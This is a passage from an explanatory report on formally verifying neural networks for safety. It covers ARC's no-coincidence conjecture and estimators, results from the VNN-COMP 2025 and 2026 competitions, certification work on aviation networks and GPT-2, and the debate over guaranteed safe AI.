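Such a circuit would almost never have property P by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each produces a forbidden output with probability of about 2^(−n). The probability that none does so is therefore about e^(−2^n), or 10^(−445) for n = 10. Some circuits have the property because of their structure. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string can identify.

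This asks for less than a proof because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject all of them, it would be an ordinary proof system, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why deciding P is coNP-hard, take any circuit D and build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when D outputs 1 on the first n bits, and flips them when D outputs 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote accidentally states the opposite.)

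Allowing V to make mistakes weakens what its acceptance shows about safety. Neyman considers circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. About 37% of these have property P by chance. V must accept all of those, and if nothing else distinguishes them, it will also accept the 63% that lack the property. Rudich's conjecture about demi-bits generators also implies that V makes mistakes, because a verifier that made none would break such a generator. So if both conjectures are true, V accepts some unsafe circuits, and its acceptance means only that a circuit's structure makes safety plausible.

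The main argument for the conjecture is an intuition Neyman takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. Neyman also reports a little experimental evidence from ARC's tests, in which small circuits with property P had a very obvious structure that explained the property.

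Neyman acknowledges that not all other researchers share the intuition. Small circuits may also be a poor guide to large ones. The estimate of e^(−2^n) relies on the unproven assumption that random reversible circuits behave like truly random permutations. The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. ARC dropped an early version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because V could satisfy it just by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Neyman thinks a similar trick might satisfy the current version. He expects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory.

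The 99% figure may not matter much. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies versions with an arbitrarily small share of mistakes.

### Estimates from the weights

By 2025, ARC had turned to a more practical goal, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, every architecture has an estimator that reads a network's weights and an explanation, and estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined but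 uses to mean that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples.

Such an explanation would be short, but the basic principle does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Under a stronger version, every training method has a corresponding way to build the explanation alongside the network, in time proportional to the training time.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success with untrained ReLU networks that have random weights. The method follows an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input. For a fixed number of layers with n units each, it needs about n times fewer steps than sampling to reach the same accuracy. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets and sometimes needed less than a hundredth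 of the arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when those probabilities were 100 times smaller than 1/N.

The results do not yet apply to networks that people use. The method relies on the values inside a random network being close to a normal distribution, and training can create exceptions that the method does not track. It also scales poorly with depth, and often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because ARC has not optimised the code. ARC has since announced a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Trained networks remain difficult even when tiny. One model in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small trained models, has only 432 parameters, and ARC says that matching the accuracy of random sampling on it would be a major research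 breakthrough.

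## What has been certified in deployed models

Formal verifiers can prove properties of trained networks far larger than the 432-parameter model on which ARC's estimators cannot yet match random sampling. The largest network in the annual verification competition has 138 million parameters. But most of these proofs cover only small changes to a single input, and many of the networks are research prototypes.

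### The 2026 verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and faced 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered 13 verifiers the following year. That competition had 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a safety property and a time limit, usually between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

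The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splits. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It judged 1,982 safe and found counterexamples for the other 1,182. The table gives its results on seven of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit | Proved safe | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
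| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
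| Photo classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which makes verification easier. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled. The transformers have two or three layers, classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and have to withstand a change of just one brightness level per pixel.

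The shares solved also depend on how the organisers and teams chose the problems. The designers of the vision transformer set, for example, removed images that a simple method could certify or an attack could break. A test on six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to certify, was less selective. It used 10,000 test images per classifier, and α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds for each image, ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was right on 83.5% of unaltered images and provably right on 66.0% when each pixel could change by two brightness levels. A wider version was right on 85.4% but provably right on only 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images.

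One set of problems in the competition uses networks like those in the hardness proofs. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per problem. So a type of problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy at this size, at least when the formulas are random.

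### Wrong answers and rounding

Five of the 13 verifiers gave no wrong answers in the main track, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set with planted counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on the sentence filters. An early version of a new verifier, Agate, gave 955, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples as wrong answers, so these numbers do not measure how often a verifier called an unsafe network safe.

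The organisers can detect a wrong "safe" verdict only if they know the right answer or another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT declared all 200 problems safe, while α,β-CROWN declared 123 safe. The competition could not test these claims because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, so its verdicts are weak evidence that all 200 problems are safe.

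Certificates would resolve such cases, but the competition does not yet require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs of safety as a longer-term goal. Producing these proofs would take considerable computing time. Three verifiers settled all 186 collision avoidance problems within 116 seconds each, whereas the proof-producing version of Marabou failed to settle some problems on the same networks in five hours, though it ran on different hardware.

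Rounding can undermine a proof about exact arithmetic, and it has also caused problems in the competition. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints slightly, within a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the stated region, and the judges run the network in one fixed software version. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on how the software does the calculation.

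A safety margin can allow for rounding errors in a deployed network. If a certificate proves that the exact output is at most 0.99, and rounding provably changes it by at most 0.001, the computed output never exceeds 0.991. The bound on rounding requires a second proof, about the hardware and software that run the network.

### Two applications from aviation

The best-known example of formal verification in this field involves 45 collision avoidance networks, prototypes for a system that guides unmanned aircraft. In 2017, checking a property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, a verifier called PyRAT proved each of the first 46 problems in the set in under three seconds.

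Of the 186 combinations of network and property, 139 are safe and 47 have counterexamples. The competition also included 50 new monotonicity problems on these networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. Verification has been at least as useful here for finding faults as for ruling them out. Even a proved property covers only one decision, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move.

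A second example comes from Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft equipment, whose three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and predict from sensor readings how long a mechanical part will last. Some of the properties to be verified require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. Others require it to change little, or only in one direction, when some readings shift. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

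### Language models

Verifying the sentence filters in the competition comes closest to verifying a safety property of a chatbot. The law may require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, but users can phrase the question in many ways. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study small networks that recognise this question.

An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the competition's version, the embedding has 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU units classifies it. Each input region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a set of rephrasings of one question. The verifier must prove that the network recognises every point in the box. A second filter does the same for medical questions. Across the two filters, the network recognised every point in 418 boxes and missed at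 least one point in 662.

These proofs cover the small classifier, but not the language model that produces the embeddings or the chatbot that answers. The boxes also capture meaning imperfectly, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be one that no user could type. Smaller boxes are easier to certify but contain fewer new phrasings.

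A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human. One of the results was instead a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the box contains this sentence, a network proven to classify everything in the box as the original question will misclassify it.

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model whose final output researchers have tried to certify. Zhang and colleagues, who know of no earlier attempt at this scale, tried to certify that the model chooses the same next token when every number in the embeddings of one text changes slightly. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so none of the infinitely many altered embeddings corresponds to a different text.

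Even this result is not quite a proof, because carrying the region through all the layers relies on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and double for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the error could still be larger than they assumed.

The strict proofs concern attention in the first layer. Earlier researchers had concluded that two of GPT-2's attention heads both detect repeated words. When the embeddings could change by 0.0005, the method proved that one head kept its main focus on the same token in all 60 test sentences, but it could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified attention in 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Random tests and attacks failed to change the result in 90.9% of cases, so the method probably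 left many stable cases uncertified.

A region must be much larger to contain other texts. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for formal fairness certificates that allow for synonyms, but Ladner and Althoff's verifier could not propagate a region of synonyms through all of GPT-2.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, so it has 50,257^1024, or about 10^4814, possible full-length inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that reads up to a million at a time has 10^5,000,000. A verifier that had certified a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26. A useful certificate would have to cover nearly all inputs at once, as the proof for a clipped output does.

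### Obstacles for larger models

Memory can limit verification even when the verifier stores no proof. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units. The hidden layer's weights take up about 4 GB, but computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took 26.8 GB.

Dividing both the weights and the calculation between two graphics processors halved peak memory, but in deeper networks it forced the verifier to use interval bounds for some units. On small digit classifiers, this changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in networks with six. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

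More hardware helps less once the verifier has to split cases. Each level of splits can double the number of cases, so doubling the hardware may allow only one more level. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also found that once splitting begins, the slopes stored for individual units, not the weights, take up the most memory.

A proof also needs a precisely defined property, and larger computers would not supply one. The properties in the competition compare numbers, such as a score with a threshold, but nobody has a comparably precise definition of a harmless answer. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. Whether "yes" is harmful depends on the drug, the dose and the user's health, which the user may not have mentioned. A developer could use a second network to judge harm, but a proof would then establish only that the second network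 classifies every answer as harmless.

Models that use tools are also harder to verify because the proof must cover what the tools return. Verifiers can do this for small control systems. One set in the competition has 12 problems about controllers whose state consists of two to six numbers, and three verifiers settled all 12. Each network includes a model of how the controlled system moves, and part of the property is that a system starting anywhere in a safe region is still in that region after one step.

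For an agent that reads web pages and runs programs, the state includes files and other people's replies. If the developer cannot limit what these contain, the proof must cover any text at every step. Safety can also be undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, as the results on looped networks showed.

A certificate applies only to one set of weights, so retraining can invalidate it. In the two-unit network y = 2b − a, the output never exceeds 1 on the square. If training changes the 2 to 2.1, the output at (0, 1) becomes 1.1, which breaks that bound. A proof can allow for small changes if the property holds with a margin, but otherwise the verifier has to run again. Rerunning it takes seconds for a collision avoidance network. A proof that depends on how people understand the network could take much longer to repair.

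### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs should become the main reason for trusting powerful AI. They rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. A powerful AI could search for proofs that people cannot find, and people would need to trust only a simple checker. They also propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which may be easier to verify.

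*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework with a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may guarantee only that the probability of harm is below some limit. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

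Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and not the physical world, so a flawless proof based on a wrong world model would offer no protection. He argued that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as the human body, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

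One answer is to use a cautious world model that includes every outcome experts cannot rule out. This works when a few quantities determine the danger. A model for a car can allow for worn brakes and a wet road and still leave many safe ways to drive, but a model for a new molecule that includes every possible effect on the body would probably rule out every use. The disagreement is therefore partly about which dangers people can model this way, and better methods for finding proofs would not settle it.

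### Certifying a component

A more modest proposal is to certify a small part of the system and leave the large network unverified. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car following another that travels at constant speed. A network receives the gap between the cars and their relative speed, and sets the braking. If the closing speed is v and the car can brake at a rate B, it needs a gap of more than v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. When v is 10 m/s and B is 5 m/s², the gap must be more than 10 metres.

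The safety argument has three parts:

1. A verifier proves that the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the gap exceeds v²/(2B).
2. A second proof translates this claim from the network's scaled numbers into metres and seconds.
3. A theorem prover uses the equations of motion to show that every controller with this property avoids a collision.

Only the first part depends on the weights, so only that part has to be repeated after retraining. The main practical difficulty is joining the parts, because verifiers and theorem provers use different languages. Komendantskaya describes Vehicle, a language that connects them, but in 2025 it worked with only one verifier, Marabou, and one proof assistant, Agda.

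Even the first proof is unnecessary if a simple program can override the network. Suppose the program checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and the network can raise the closing speed by at most 3 metres per second squared. Starting at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by at most 1.015 metres before the next check. The closing speed is then at most 10.3 metres per second, and braking in time requires a gap of more than 10.61 metres. The cars therefore do not collide if the program lets the network control the car only when the gap exceeds 11.7 metres and otherwise brakes fully. The proof is equally short for a network with a trillion weights. But it assumes that the sensors are accurate, the brakes work and the car in front keeps its speed, so Dickson's objection still applies to these assumptions.

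A language model has no obvious equivalent of a stopping distance. A certified filter can screen its inputs, but the proof guarantees only how the filter classifies them. A guarantee about the whole system would also need a proof that everything the filter lets through is safe for the model to answer.

Generated code is a better candidate. A language model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker can verify the proof without any information about the model. Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, is a program that its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but this is evidence from testing rather than a proof. If Vibecheck also produced certificates, its users would not need to trust the generated code.

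In 2026, developers' arguments that a whole language model is safe enough to release, called safety cases, rely on evidence other than proofs. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, ask testers to break the model's safeguards, monitor its use and restrict access to its riskiest abilities.
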